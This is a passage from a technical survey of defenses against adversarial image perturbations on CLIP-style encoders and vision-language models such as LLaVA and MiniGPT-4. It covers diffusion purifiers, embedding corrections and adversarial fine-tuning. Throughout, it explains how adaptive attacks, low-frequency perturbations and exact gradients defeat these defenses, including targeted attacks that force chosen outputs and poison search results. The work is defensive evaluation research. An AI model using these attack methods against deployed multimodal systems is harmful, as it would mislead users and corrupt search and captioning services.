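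One of the tests is relevant to the autoencoder defense in the previous section. Nie and colleagues tested several generative models as purifiers for a network that detects eyeglasses in portraits. They attacked at 16/255, treating the purifier as if it changed nothing and averaging over its random draws. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% with a large VAE as the purifier, but only from 94% to 91% with DiffPure at t = 0.5. Akbarian and colleagues used a different VAE, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it adds to the doubts about their adaptive test. DiffPure could use this much noise because its model generated only faces, and glasses are a large feature of a face. Photographs of arbitrary subjects would lose too much of their content at t = 0.5.

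When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 dropped from 71% to 40%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who also know the random draws, and concluded that diffusion purifiers mostly evade attacks through randomness and have little ability to remove a perturbation. If so, their measured robustness depends heavily on how well an attack handles randomness.

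### What the first evaluations got wrong

An exact gradient through DiffPure requires the intermediate image from every denoising step, and storing them all takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backward from the output to recover the gradient. The result is exact in theory, but in practice numerical errors build up and the attacker follows a poor gradient.

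*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with a shorter copy of the defense. The copy removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so its gradient fits in memory. The attack ran 200 rounds of PGD and averaged 20 random draws in each. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47%, compared with 74% under the adjoint method. *ADBM* (2024) reported a similar figure, 46%, using full gradients.

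Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found further errors in the gradient code of earlier studies, such as rounding differences that made the forward and backward passes use slightly different time steps. They also objected that most earlier studies judged an attack's success by purifying the finished adversarial image once and checking the label. Suppose the classifier mislabels an image after one in five random purifications. A single check counts that attack as a failure 80% of the time, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of succeeding at least once.

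The table shows how DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depends on these choices.

| Evaluation | Gradient through the purifier | The attack succeeds if | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint method | one purified copy gets a wrong label | 71% |
| Lee and Kim | none (purifier treated as if it changed nothing) | one purified copy gets a wrong label | 81% |
| Lee and Kim | adjoint method | one purified copy gets a wrong label | 74% |
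| Lee and Kim | direct, through a shorter copy | one purified copy gets a wrong label | 47% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | the vote of ten copies is wrong | 39% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | any of ten copies gets a wrong label | 17% |

Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier, which should if anything have helped the defense. On ImageNet at 4/255, they measured robust accuracy of 12% to 21% when one misclassified copy out of eight counted as a failure, and 30% to 33% when the copies voted. The stricter count fits a search index better, because a seller on an online marketplace can upload the same picture repeatedly until one copy embeds as intended.

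These results reversed the comparison with adversarial training. In Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 tests, the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design kept 66% accuracy, compared with 47% for DiffPure. Combining the two defenses lowered accuracy, although Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helps. One adversarially trained classifier kept 69% on its own, but 58% behind a diffusion purifier at t = 0.1 and 53% at t = 0.2.

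Later purifiers have had similar trouble. MimicDiffusion builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 93% accuracy under attack, but its gradients ignored the guidance, which is the only way the input affects the output. Kassis and colleagues included the guidance and measured 3% accuracy when one misclassified copy out of 128 purified copies counted as a failure, and 26% when the prediction was decided by a vote across the copies.

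### Perturbations that survive the noise

As the 10×10 patch in the worked example suggests, an attacker can beat even a majority vote by shifting neighboring pixels together. Kassis and colleagues did this by passing the attacked image through a chain of adjustable blurring filters and optimizing the filters together with the perturbation. This produced a low-frequency perturbation, which varies slowly across the image. Accuracy with a majority vote fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to 0% for all three ImageNet classifiers.

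This attack limits a learned measure of visible difference instead of bounding the perturbation by ε, so individual pixels may change by more than 8/255, and the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. The distinction hardly matters for a search engine or a captioning model, since an attacker only needs the image to look normal. The perturbations that Shaar and colleagues made in an autoencoder's latent code are smooth for a similar reason.

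*TARO* (2026) repeated the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 and also measured 0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers. Its own purifier, which uses a diffusion model in an optimization procedure, kept substantially more accuracy. This is encouraging, but DiffPure's history is a good reason to wait until someone other than the designers has attacked it.

### DiffCAP: adding noise until the embedding settles

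DiffPure uses the same noise level for every image. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, choose it separately for each image, with the help of the encoder. Their method, DiffCAP, works as follows:

1. Raise the diffusion time by 0.01 and add the corresponding noise to the image.
2. Embed the noised image with a CLIP image encoder.
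3. Compute the cosine similarity with the embedding from the previous step.
4. Repeat until the similarity reaches 0.96, then denoise the image with a pretrained diffusion model.

The idea is that an adversarial embedding depends on exact pixel values, so the first noise added changes it a lot. Once the perturbation has lost its effect, further noise changes the embedding only slowly. Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarities of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, then used the clean images' average similarity at that point as the threshold. The threshold hardly depends on the encoder, ranging from 0.956 to 0.967 across five CLIP models. It varies a little with the type of image, from 0.95 for color photographs to 0.97 for black-and-white sketches.

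DiffCAP stops adding noise once the image's embedding settles, but a settled embedding can still be wrong. For example, two images of almost pure noise have similar embeddings. An attacker could also exploit the stopping rule by optimizing an illusion over slightly noised copies of itself. If its embedding then barely changes at the first step, DiffCAP stops after adding very little noise.

Fu and colleagues partly guard against early stopping by setting a minimum diffusion time of 0.04 for attacks above 4/255. But an operator doesn't know in advance how strong an attack will be, and would have to apply the minimum to every image. Even then, the noise is only about as large as a 16/255 perturbation (see the table of noise levels). DiffPure's ImageNet setting makes the noise four times as large.

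### What the recovery guarantee covers

Fu and colleagues also prove that, after enough noise, a classifier will most often give an attacked image its original label. The proof uses randomized smoothing, a standard technique for certifying classifiers. Let σ = √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) be the size of the noise relative to the image. Suppose that with this noise, the clean image gets its label with a probability of at least p₁ and any other label with a probability of at most p₂. The attacked image then keeps the label as long as

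length of the perturbation < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the length is the square root of the sum of squared changes.

At ᾱ = 0.85, σ is 0.42. If the classifier is very reliable under noise, with p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.21 × 4.65 = 0.98. A 224×224 color image has 150,528 values. Changing each by 2/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1, and changing each by 16/255 gives one of length 49. So the weakest attack in the experiments is about six times too long for the guarantee at this noise level, and a typical illusion is fifty times too long. More noise raises the limit but makes the clean image harder to recognize.

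The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. The clean image must keep its label at every noise level up to t = 1, where almost nothing of it remains, and the classifier's output must not change when all pixel values shrink by the same factor. The guarantee applies to the noised image, but the encoder receives the denoised one, and Fu and colleagues only expect the diffusion model to restore it faithfully. The theorem helps explain why noise can work, but it doesn't guarantee any of the results below.

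### Scores on captions, questions and labels

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP with OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which describe images and answer questions about them, and with CLIP as a zero-shot classifier. The table gives selected scores on clean images and, after the arrow, on images attacked at 4/255 without knowledge of the defense. Caption scores (CIDEr) measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The other figures are percentages of correct answers. JPEG-DL is a trainable version of JPEG compression.

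| Model and test | No defense | JPEG-DL | DiffPure | DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, COCO captions | 116 → 3 | 113 → 77 | 107 → 105 | 120 → 117 |
| LLaVA, general questions | 75 → 0 | 69 → 46 | 67 → 66 | 70 → 69 |
| LLaVA, questions about text in images | 37 → 0 | 35 → 21 | 21 → 22 | 28 → 29 |
| CLIP, CalTech101 | 83 → 0 | 84 → 33 | 84 → 83 | 83 → 81 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-R | 88 → 0 | 88 → 16 | 81 → 80 | 87 → 81 |

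Both diffusion purifiers remove nearly all of the attacks' effect, but they also lower performance on clean images. The loss is clearest for images containing text, where small shapes determine the meaning. On these, DiffCAP lowers a clean score of 37 points by 9, and DiffPure lowers it by 16. A search engine that has to distinguish thousands of similar product photographs would probably lose accuracy in the same way.

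DiffCAP's lead over DiffPure comes partly from using less noise overall. Fu and colleagues ran DiffPure at t = 0.075, a value from the original CIFAR-10 experiments. When they lowered it to 0.02, DiffCAP's lead on LLaVA captions shrank from 11–12 points to 5–6 for attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. But at 8/255 the lower setting was too weak, and DiffCAP led by 18 points. Adjusting the noise to each image seems to help when attack strength varies.

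DiffCAP also protected against attacks at 16/255, the perturbation bound in the illusion benchmark. LLaVA's caption score on attacked COCO images was 1.5 without a defense and 110 with DiffCAP, close to its score of 116 on clean images.

These attacks only tried to make the answers wrong. A smaller experiment is closer to illusions, because the attacker wanted MiniGPT-4 to produce one particular text. One version of the attack moves the image's CLIP embedding toward that of a target picture. Fu and colleagues scored the similarity between the model's answer and the attacker's text. The score averaged 0.42 for clean images and 0.73 for attacked ones. DiffCAP reduced the score for attacked images to 0.47, and it reduced the score for a stronger version of the attack from 0.76 to 0.44. The results suggest that DiffCAP would stop illusions that were not designed to evade it. However, the experiments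 did not include ImageBind, retrieval or hubs, and the attacker in this experiment did not adapt to DiffCAP.

### An adaptive attack without the purifier's gradient

Fu and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on captioning and question answering, at 8/255 with 100 images per dataset. In each of 50 rounds, the attacker ran the entire defense forward, including the stopping rule. To compute the gradient, the attacker assumed that DiffCAP left its input unchanged, rather than backpropagating through it. One version averaged the gradient over three random runs.

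DiffCAP defended well against the attacks. With the defense, LLaVA's caption score on COCO fell from 122 on clean images to 115 under the averaged attack. The largest losses across both models and all four datasets were 13 to 15 points.

The same shortcut made DiffPure look much stronger than it was. Lee and Kim measured 81% accuracy with the shortcut and 47% with better gradients. Kassis and colleagues measured 72% and 39% for a majority vote. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that the shortcut fails because diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images. The shortcut treats a defense as if it changed nothing, which is a fair approximation for JPEG and blurring because they leave an image nearly as it was.

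DiffCAP's own results suggest that the attack used to test it was weak. Averaging over random runs should help an attacker, but in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the defended model scored higher with averaging than without it. Images from the averaged attack, which was meant to defeat DiffCAP, lowered OpenFlamingo's COCO score to 29 without the defense but only to 83 with it.

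A better test looks feasible. DiffCAP denoises in steps of 0.015, so an image at t = 0.04 needs only about three steps, and computing the exact gradient takes much less work than for a purifier with dozens. The stopping rule has no useful gradient, but an attacker can record where it stopped in the forward pass and hold that point fixed. Lee and Kim's settings of 200 rounds with 20 draws each would require 4,000 purifications per image. At 1.1 seconds each, that is about 73 minutes, plus the time for the gradients. Few attackers would consider that too much computation for a hub that could appear in thousands of searches.

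DiffCAP takes an average of 1.1 seconds to purify an image on a data-center graphics card, compared with 2.3 seconds for DiffPure. Nearly all of DiffCAP's time goes into denoising, since checking the embedding takes about 6 milliseconds per step. The delay is acceptable for one caption, but purifying a million images would take about 13 days on one card, or 27 with DiffPure.

### CoDefend: training the purifier on attacked images

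The diffusion models in DiffPure and DiffCAP were not trained on attacked images. *CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that edits pictures according to written instructions, on pairs of attacked and clean images. The instruction is to remove adversarial noise while preserving detail. In training, the network receives a noised encoding of the clean image, with the attacked image as a guide, and learns to predict the added noise. *CODEFEND* also uses a language model to add a protective phrase to the beginning of the user's question.

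In their most informative test, Zhu and colleagues trained their purifier, CoDefend, on one attack, BARD, and tried it against that attack and three others on the models BLIP, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. Without a defense, attacks aimed at a particular caption succeeded 77% to 100% of the time. CoDefend and DiffPure both reduced this to 0%, but CoDefend preserved more of the picture. On clean images, the match between caption and picture fell by 4% to 6% with CoDefend and by 10% to 17% with DiffPure. For BLIP-2 under the BARD attack, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 23% without a defense to 53% with DiffPure and 64% with CoDefend.

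The added phrase helped less. It raised BLIP-2's accuracy by one or two points but lowered BLIP's by six to eight, so an operator might do better without it.

Zhu and colleagues tested only captioning and question answering, not hubs or illusions in ImageBind, and reported no attack adapted to the defense. An adaptive attack would need gradients through the guide image, the path that the first evaluation of MimicDiffusion missed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method adds a noticeable delay but do not say how long it is.

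### Sound

AudioPure applies the same idea to recordings. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) explains that DiffPure could not be used unchanged because its diffusion model takes inputs of fixed width and height, while recordings vary in length. AudioPure adds a small amount of noise directly to the waveform, runs the last part of a pretrained audio diffusion model's denoising process, and passes the result to a classifier.

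AudioPure is mainly used for recognizing single spoken commands. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that a later method, WavePurifier, handles longer utterances, and that research on audio purification has concentrated on speech recognition. The paper extends purification to detecting faked voices and adjusts its strength according to the detector's response to each recording, much as DiffCAP does with CLIP's response. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) builds on AudioPure for systems that identify people by voice.

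No published work appears to test these purifiers on ImageBind or AudioCLIP. Good results on speech might not carry over, because these encoders also have to recognize barking, engines and rain, which a diffusion model trained on speech would probably distort. A defender would therefore need a model trained on a much wider range of recordings, and would need to test it properly against adaptive attacks. Kassis and colleagues expect speech purifiers to share the weaknesses they found in image purifiers, because their exact gradient calculation depends only on the denoising process. Their low-frequency attack would need filters designed for sound.

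## CLIPure: correcting the embedding instead of the image

Purifying an image means regenerating about 150,000 pixel values, but a classifier or search engine uses only the few hundred numbers in the image's embedding. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) encodes the image unchanged, then moves its embedding toward where the embeddings of clean images lie. The method needs no training. In its first tests, it was about twice as accurate under attack as the best fine-tuned CLIP encoders, but those tests relied on faulty gradients, and neither version of CLIPure has withstood an attack with working gradients.

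### Why embeddings, and why only their direction

Purification needs some estimate of how natural an input is, so that it can move unnatural inputs toward likelier ones. Zhang, Bi and colleagues describe an attack as a random process that turns clean inputs into attacked ones, and purification as the same process run backward. They define the purification risk as the mismatch between the two and show that it is at least

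½σ²Δt · E‖∇log p(x̂)‖² − KL(attacked ‖ clean)

where x̂ is an attacked input, p is the probability density of clean inputs, σ and Δt are the strength and duration of the noise in the process, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The first term is small where the density changes smoothly. The second lowers the total when attacked inputs are easy to tell from clean ones.

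Embeddings looked better on the second count. On 512 ImageNet images, a diffusion model of pixels gave clean and attacked images almost the same likelihood, while the divergence between clean and attacked images was several orders of magnitude larger for likelihoods computed in CLIP's embedding space. This support is weaker than it seems because the formula gives only a lower bound on the risk, so a low value allows good purification without guaranteeing it. The attacks in this comparison also weren't designed to keep the likelihood of the embedding high, as an adaptive attack could be.

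CLIPure changes only the direction of the embedding because CLIP compares vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores length. When Zhang, Bi and colleagues updated the whole vector instead, they found it hard to get above 10% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, whatever settings they tried.

### The two versions step by step

Both versions use a neutral text, "a photo of a.", with the class name left out. Its embedding, b, is an average over 80 such templates.

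CLIPure-Cos treats the cosine similarity between the image and the neutral text as the image's log-likelihood. If u is the direction of the image embedding, and both u and b have length 1, each step is

u ← u + η · (b − cos(u, b) · u), followed by rescaling u to length 1

where η is the step size. The bracket is the part of b at right angles to u, so the step turns u toward the neutral text. After ten steps, CLIP classifies the corrected embedding as usual.

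CLIPure-Diff replaces the cosine with a diffusion model over embeddings. It uses the "prior" from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, a network that learned to generate CLIP image embeddings from text embeddings. Each of its ten steps works as follows:

1. Split the embedding into a length and a direction u.
2. Mix the embedding with random noise, at one of the highest noise levels.
3. Let the network predict the noise, with b as its text input.
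4. Take minus the squared prediction error as the log-likelihood, since the network predicts best for embeddings like those it was trained on.
5. Move u a step along the gradient of this log-likelihood and restore the original length.

### One correction in two dimensions

Let the neutral text be b = (1, 0), the text "car" (0.8, 0.6) and the text "dog" (0.8, −0.6). An attacker has moved a photograph of a dog to u = (0.6, 0.8), where its cosine is 0.96 with "car" and 0 with "dog". Its cosine with b is 0.6, so the gradient is

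(1, 0) − 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

With η = 0.5, the step moves the vector to (0.92, 0.56), or (0.85, 0.52) after rescaling. Its angle to the neutral text has fallen from 53 degrees to 31. Its cosine with "dog" has risen to 0.37, but its cosine with "car" is now 0.995, so the label is still wrong.

The example shows a general limit of CLIPure-Cos. Each step only rescales u and adds some multiple of b, so the final vector always has the form αu + βb. The score of a class with text t is then proportional to

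α · cos(u, t) + β · cos(b, t).

The second cosine is the same for every image. It favors classes whose names lie near the neutral text, and when α is positive, the correction can't reverse the order of two classes that are equally near it. Zhang, Bi and colleagues found that the neutral text lies at the center of the class texts in CLIP, so this term probably does little to restore the right label.

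The published setting also uses a large step size of 30. In the example, the first step overshoots to (0.82, −0.57) and the second swings back to (0.61, 0.79). After ten steps, the vector is at (0.65, 0.76), four degrees from where it began. Zhang, Bi and colleagues later identified this swing as the reason CLIPure-Cos is as accurate as plain CLIP on clean images.

### The scores as first published

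The main test used 1,000 images from each of 13 datasets, which included photographs of cars, flowers and pets, satellite images, and textures. The attacks were AutoAttack's gradient-based ones. Zhang, Bi and colleagues compared CLIPure with methods including TeCoA and FARE, two adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255, as first published | Time per image |
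|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defense | 73% | 0% | 0.36 ms |
| TeCoA | 54% | 32% | – |
| FARE | 61% | 32% | – |
| CLIPure-Diff | 71% | 63% | 10 ms |
| CLIPure-Cos | 73% | 67% | 0.41 ms |

The times are averages over 100 small images on a consumer graphics card, where DiffPure took 2.2 seconds per image. For a million images, CLIPure-Cos would add less than a minute and CLIPure-Diff about 2.75 hours.

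The scores already showed one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. CLIPure-Diff scored slightly higher against the larger perturbation than the smaller one on three datasets: 66.3% at 4/255 and 65.9% at 2/255 on car photographs, 42.9% and 41.5% on satellite images, and 52.0% and 51.4% on pathology images. Zhang, Bi and colleagues first attributed the car result to the diffusion model's randomness.

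### Gradients through every correction step

To attack CLIPure, an attacker needs to know how a small change in the image alters the embedding after the tenth step. Leaving out the rescaling, each step multiplies a small change in u by

I + η · ∇²log p(u)

where I, the identity matrix, passes the change on as it is, and the second term accounts for the correction itself changing when u does. PyTorch, the software used for the tests, leaves out the second term unless the programmer sets an option called create_graph, and the original evaluation did not set it. The attack therefore treated every correction as a constant.

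With a step size of 30, the missing term is large. In the worked example, suppose the attacker nudges u in a third dimension, at right angles to both u and b. The first step multiplies the nudge by 1 − 30 × 0.6 = −17 before rescaling, but the faulty gradient gives a factor of 1.

*TARO* repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the full gradient, using AutoAttack at 8/255. CLIPure-Cos fell from the published 91.1% to 0.0%, and CLIPure-Diff from 88.0% to 0.0%.

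Zhang, Bi and colleagues have since acknowledged the mistake in an appendix to their paper, which also reports two further tests at 8/255. One used Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's output scores. CLIPure-Cos averaged 3.6% over the 13 datasets, the same as CLIP without a defense, which fits the algebra above. CLIPure-Diff averaged 60%. The other test used BPDA and reduced CLIPure-Diff to 0.1%.

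The revised paper is inconsistent about what this means. Its summary still describes CLIPure-Diff as exceedingly robust, and one table still lists both versions at over 93% under BPDA. The 0.1% figure is more believable because it agrees with the independent result in *TARO*. CLIPure-Diff's 60% under Square Attack may be partly due to its random noise, which makes it hard to determine during a random search whether a change has helped. The 60% is evidence of some protection against attackers who can only submit queries.

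The Square Attack table isn't a reliable comparison of CLIPure-Diff with fine-tuned encoders, because it lists the same clean accuracy for TeCoA, FARE and CLIPure-Cos on every dataset. Their average is 73%, although the earlier table had TeCoA at 54% and FARE at 61%. All three rows may come from the same ordinary CLIP weights. Against attackers with working gradients, the order in the first table is reversed. The fine-tuned encoders have no correction loop for this error to affect, and they keep 32% accuracy at 4/255.

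### Would CLIPure undo an illusion?

No published test measures this directly. The attacks on CLIPure only had to cause a wrong label, and the main tests used a bound of 4/255, a quarter of the 16/255 in the illusion benchmark. The following analysis is therefore inferred from the method and from measurements of other attacks.

CLIPure-Cos would probably rate an illusion as more natural than a real photograph. In the ImageBind measurements from the first section, the center of the text queries has an average cosine of 0.454 with a single query, and a random image has an average cosine of 0.014 with the queries, so the random image's cosine with the center is about 0.014/0.454 = 0.03. An illusion with an alignment of 0.96 to an average text would have a cosine with the center of roughly 0.96 × 0.454 = 0.44, if the rest of its embedding is unrelated to the center. A neutral text near the center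 would therefore give the illusion a much higher likelihood than a genuine image. Rotating the illusion's embedding farther toward that text would still leave the attacker's target ranked above any class equally close to the neutral text.

Hubs have a similar advantage, because they already lie near the center of the queries, roughly where CLIPure-Cos sends every image.

CLIPure-Diff is more likely to detect an illusion, because its diffusion model was trained on the embeddings of real images, and an alignment of 0.96 with a text is far outside their range. Zhang, Bi and colleagues found that an ordinary attack also left the image abnormally close to the top-ranked wrong class names. But detecting an unnatural embedding isn't enough to recover the original. The nearest natural embedding to an illusion aimed at "fire hydrant" could well belong to a real photograph of a hydrant. The correction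 might then even help the attacker, since Sawai and Zhou's attacks on a captioning model worked better when the embedding stayed on the image side of the modality gap. A defender would also need to train a new diffusion model for ImageBind, because DALL-E 2's prior only fits CLIP.

### Counterattacks and corrections based on altered copies

Other defenses look for the right direction in the image itself. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* proposes Test-time Counterattacks (TTC), in which the defender adds a second perturbation to the incoming image. This counter-perturbation δ is chosen to

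maximize ‖θ(x + δ) − θ(x)‖, with no pixel value changed by more than 4/255.

The method aims to push an attacked image out of the small region where the attacker has placed it, but its objective rewards large movement in any direction. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends the method by using several views of the image to guide the counterattack.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) estimates the direction of the correction without changing the pixels. It embeds a mirrored copy of the image and four copies rotated by 15 or 30 degrees either way, then computes each copy's drift, which is the difference between its embedding and the original's. The drifts tend to point in similar directions for attacked images and in different directions for clean ones. If the average cosine between the drifts and their mean is above 0.85, the defense moves the embedding by seven times the mean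 drift, well past the copies. The printed formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, which would move the embedding away from the copies. Processing a thousand images takes 18 seconds, compared with 4 for plain CLIP and 21 for TTC.

Across 13 datasets at 4/255, ATAC labelled 81% of attacked images correctly but only 60% of clean ones. An attack can't make an image's subject clearer, so the extra accuracy must come from label information in the attack. An untargeted attack uses the true label to push the embedding directly away from it, so a defense that reverses the push returns the embedding to the label. *AGC* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap for a related method, which turns the embedding toward, and usually past, the average embedding of 32 copies of the image with altered perspective. One model scored 30% on clean satellite images and 93% on attacked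 ones.

Su and Balogh tested this explanation by reducing the attacker's use of the true label. They also wrote two adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the defense. "Avoid" is meant to keep the drifts scattered so that the correction stays off. "Lure" makes the drifts agree so that the correction switches on and moves the embedding to a wrong class.

| Attack at 4/255 | ATAC accuracy, average of six datasets |
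|---|---|
| Ordinary untargeted PGD | 81% |
| Stops as soon as the label is wrong | 54% |
| Moves the embedding as far as possible, ignoring labels | 38% |
| Aims at a chosen wrong label | 35% |
| Adaptive, "Avoid" | 24% |
| Adaptive, "Lure" | 7% |

The two adaptive attacks were tested on a partly different set of six datasets, on which ordinary PGD left 77%. TTC did worse on that set, with 16% under ordinary PGD and 1% under a version of Lure adapted to it. This is the most thorough adaptive test of these embedding corrections and counterattacks, and the attacks removed nearly all the protection. Su and Balogh count the attack's longer running time as a benefit of ATAC, but 0.65 seconds per image is too short to deter most attackers.

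The attack aimed at a chosen wrong label is the most similar to an illusion. It leaves 35% when the attacker ignores the defense, and a targeted version of Lure would presumably leave much less. An attacker creating an illusion also has a perturbation bound four times as large.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) did test at 16/255 in *ReACT-CLIP*. Their defense adds weak and then stronger noise to the image and compares how far the embedding moves each time. It then makes ten more copies of the image, adding more noise the larger the relative increase in movement. Unless the image appears clean, it moves the embedding toward the average of the copies' embeddings and beyond it, to twice the distance. Averaged over 12 datasets, accuracy was 58% to 61% at every bound from 1/255 to 16/255, and 65% on clean images. At 16/255, TTC had 6% accuracy and its multi-view successor had 9%.

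All of these attacks targeted plain CLIP, with the defense added afterward. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls this standard procedure for such defenses and justifies it by assuming that attackers have the public model but don't know about the defense. That assumption is hard to rely on for ReACT-CLIP because its code is public. An adaptive attack would need about 14 encoder passes per step, and every part of the defense has a usable gradient except the switch that turns the correction on.

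## Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP image encoders: TeCoA and FARE

Purifiers, detectors and embedding corrections leave the encoder's weights unchanged, so an attacker who gets past them reaches an encoder that is still vulnerable. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the weights so that small perturbations move the embedding less. It also simplifies evaluation, because the defense is inside the encoder and an ordinary white-box attack on the encoder is already an adaptive attack.

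### An attack inside the training loop

Adversarial fine-tuning searches for the perturbation that makes the training loss as large as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that perturbed image:

minimize over φ: Σᵢ max L(φ, zᵢ), where no pixel value of zᵢ differs from xᵢ by more than ε.

Here φ is the image encoder, xᵢ is the i-th training image, zᵢ is a perturbed version of xᵢ, and L is the loss. The inner maximization uses PGD, as an attacker would, but with only a few steps. Training computes new perturbations for each batch against the latest encoder weights. The search usually finds a strong perturbation but can miss the strongest one, so the training doesn't guarantee robustness.

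TeCoA and FARE, the two best-known versions for CLIP, differ in the loss. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the first, whose name stands for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. For an image with label y, its loss is

L = −log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))) ]

where ψ is CLIP's text encoder, which stays fixed, tₖ is the sentence "a photo of a …" for class k, t_y is the sentence for the correct class, and the sum runs over all classes. The loss is low when the perturbed image lies closer to the correct sentence than to the others. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains that standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the link between images and texts, which this loss preserves. Mao and colleagues reported an average gain in robustness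 of more than 31 points over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) identifies two problems with TeCoA. Its loss involves only the sentences for the training classes, usually those of ImageNet, so training can distort how images relate to other text. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of embeddings, so training can change their length arbitrarily. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it can affect the many captioning models that use embeddings without rescaling them.

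Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), replaces the loss with

L = ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, whose weights stay fixed, x is the clean image, z is its perturbed version, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. FARE needs no labels and no text encoder. The clean image is one of the allowed versions of itself, so a low loss also keeps its embedding close to the original. A captioning model built on CLIP can therefore use the new encoder without retraining.

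Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far the embeddings of 500 ImageNet images moved from the original CLIP embeddings. The table gives the square roots of their average squared distances.

| Distance from the original CLIP embedding | CLIP | TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | 17.1 | 6.9 |
| Image attacked at 4/255 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 9.0 |

FARE cuts the distance under attack to less than a third. TeCoA's embeddings are far from the originals even on clean images, but the attack adds little to that distance. They may therefore be quite stable relative to TeCoA's own clean embeddings, but the measurement doesn't test this.

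### How far an illusion has to move

FARE's loss is directly relevant to illusions. If a bounded perturbation can move an embedding only a short distance, the attacker can't move it to a distant target, however good their optimizer is.

In the three-number example from the first section, a dog photograph has the embedding (6, 3, −2), of length 7. Its cosine with "a photo of a car" is 0.03, an angle of 88 degrees. To reach an alignment of 0.96, as illusions on ImageBind do, the attacker has to reduce the angle to 16 degrees. This 72-degree turn requires moving the embedding by at least 7 × sin 72° ≈ 6.7. If the encoder limits the movement to 3, the embedding can turn by at most 25 degrees, and the alignment can't exceed 0.45.

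But an encoder that limits movement to 3 still allows a wrong classification, even though it prevents every strong illusion. At (4.5, 4.5, −2), only 2.1 away from the original embedding, the car sentence is already as close as the dog sentence. With a thousand classes instead of two, the nearest wrong label is usually even closer.

Zhang and colleagues raised a similar objection to hardened encoders. They saw no clear way to stop an attacker from moving an input closer to a text than genuine images are, even with very fine control over how much an embedding can change, because genuine images aren't very close to their texts.

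### Accuracy at 2/255 and 4/255

Schlarmann and colleagues' main comparison used a large CLIP encoder (ViT-L/14) and the first two attacks of AutoAttack, with 1,000 images per dataset. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets not used for fine-tuning.

| Encoder | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: 2/255 | ImageNet: 4/255 | Other datasets: clean | Other datasets: 2/255 | Other datasets: 4/255 |
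|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75% | 0% | 0% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80% | 62% | 37% | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74% | 46% | 17% | 67% | 43% | 21% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75% | 61% | 44% | 54% | 42% | 32% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70% | 52% | 33% | 61% | 46% | 32% |

TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained with. On the other datasets, the two are about equally robust, but FARE's clean accuracy is seven points higher. Results on those datasets are the better guide for search engines and other systems with open-ended queries.

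Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, or about 2.6 million images, which is 0.02% of the 12.8 billion used in CLIP's original training. The ten PGD steps make each image take roughly ten times as much compute, which brings the total to the 0.2% of CLIP's training compute that Schlarmann and colleagues report. The fine-tuned encoder has the same size and speed as the original. Neither method changes the text encoder, so stored text embeddings stay valid, but a search engine has to embed its images again.

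### Stronger encoders since 2024

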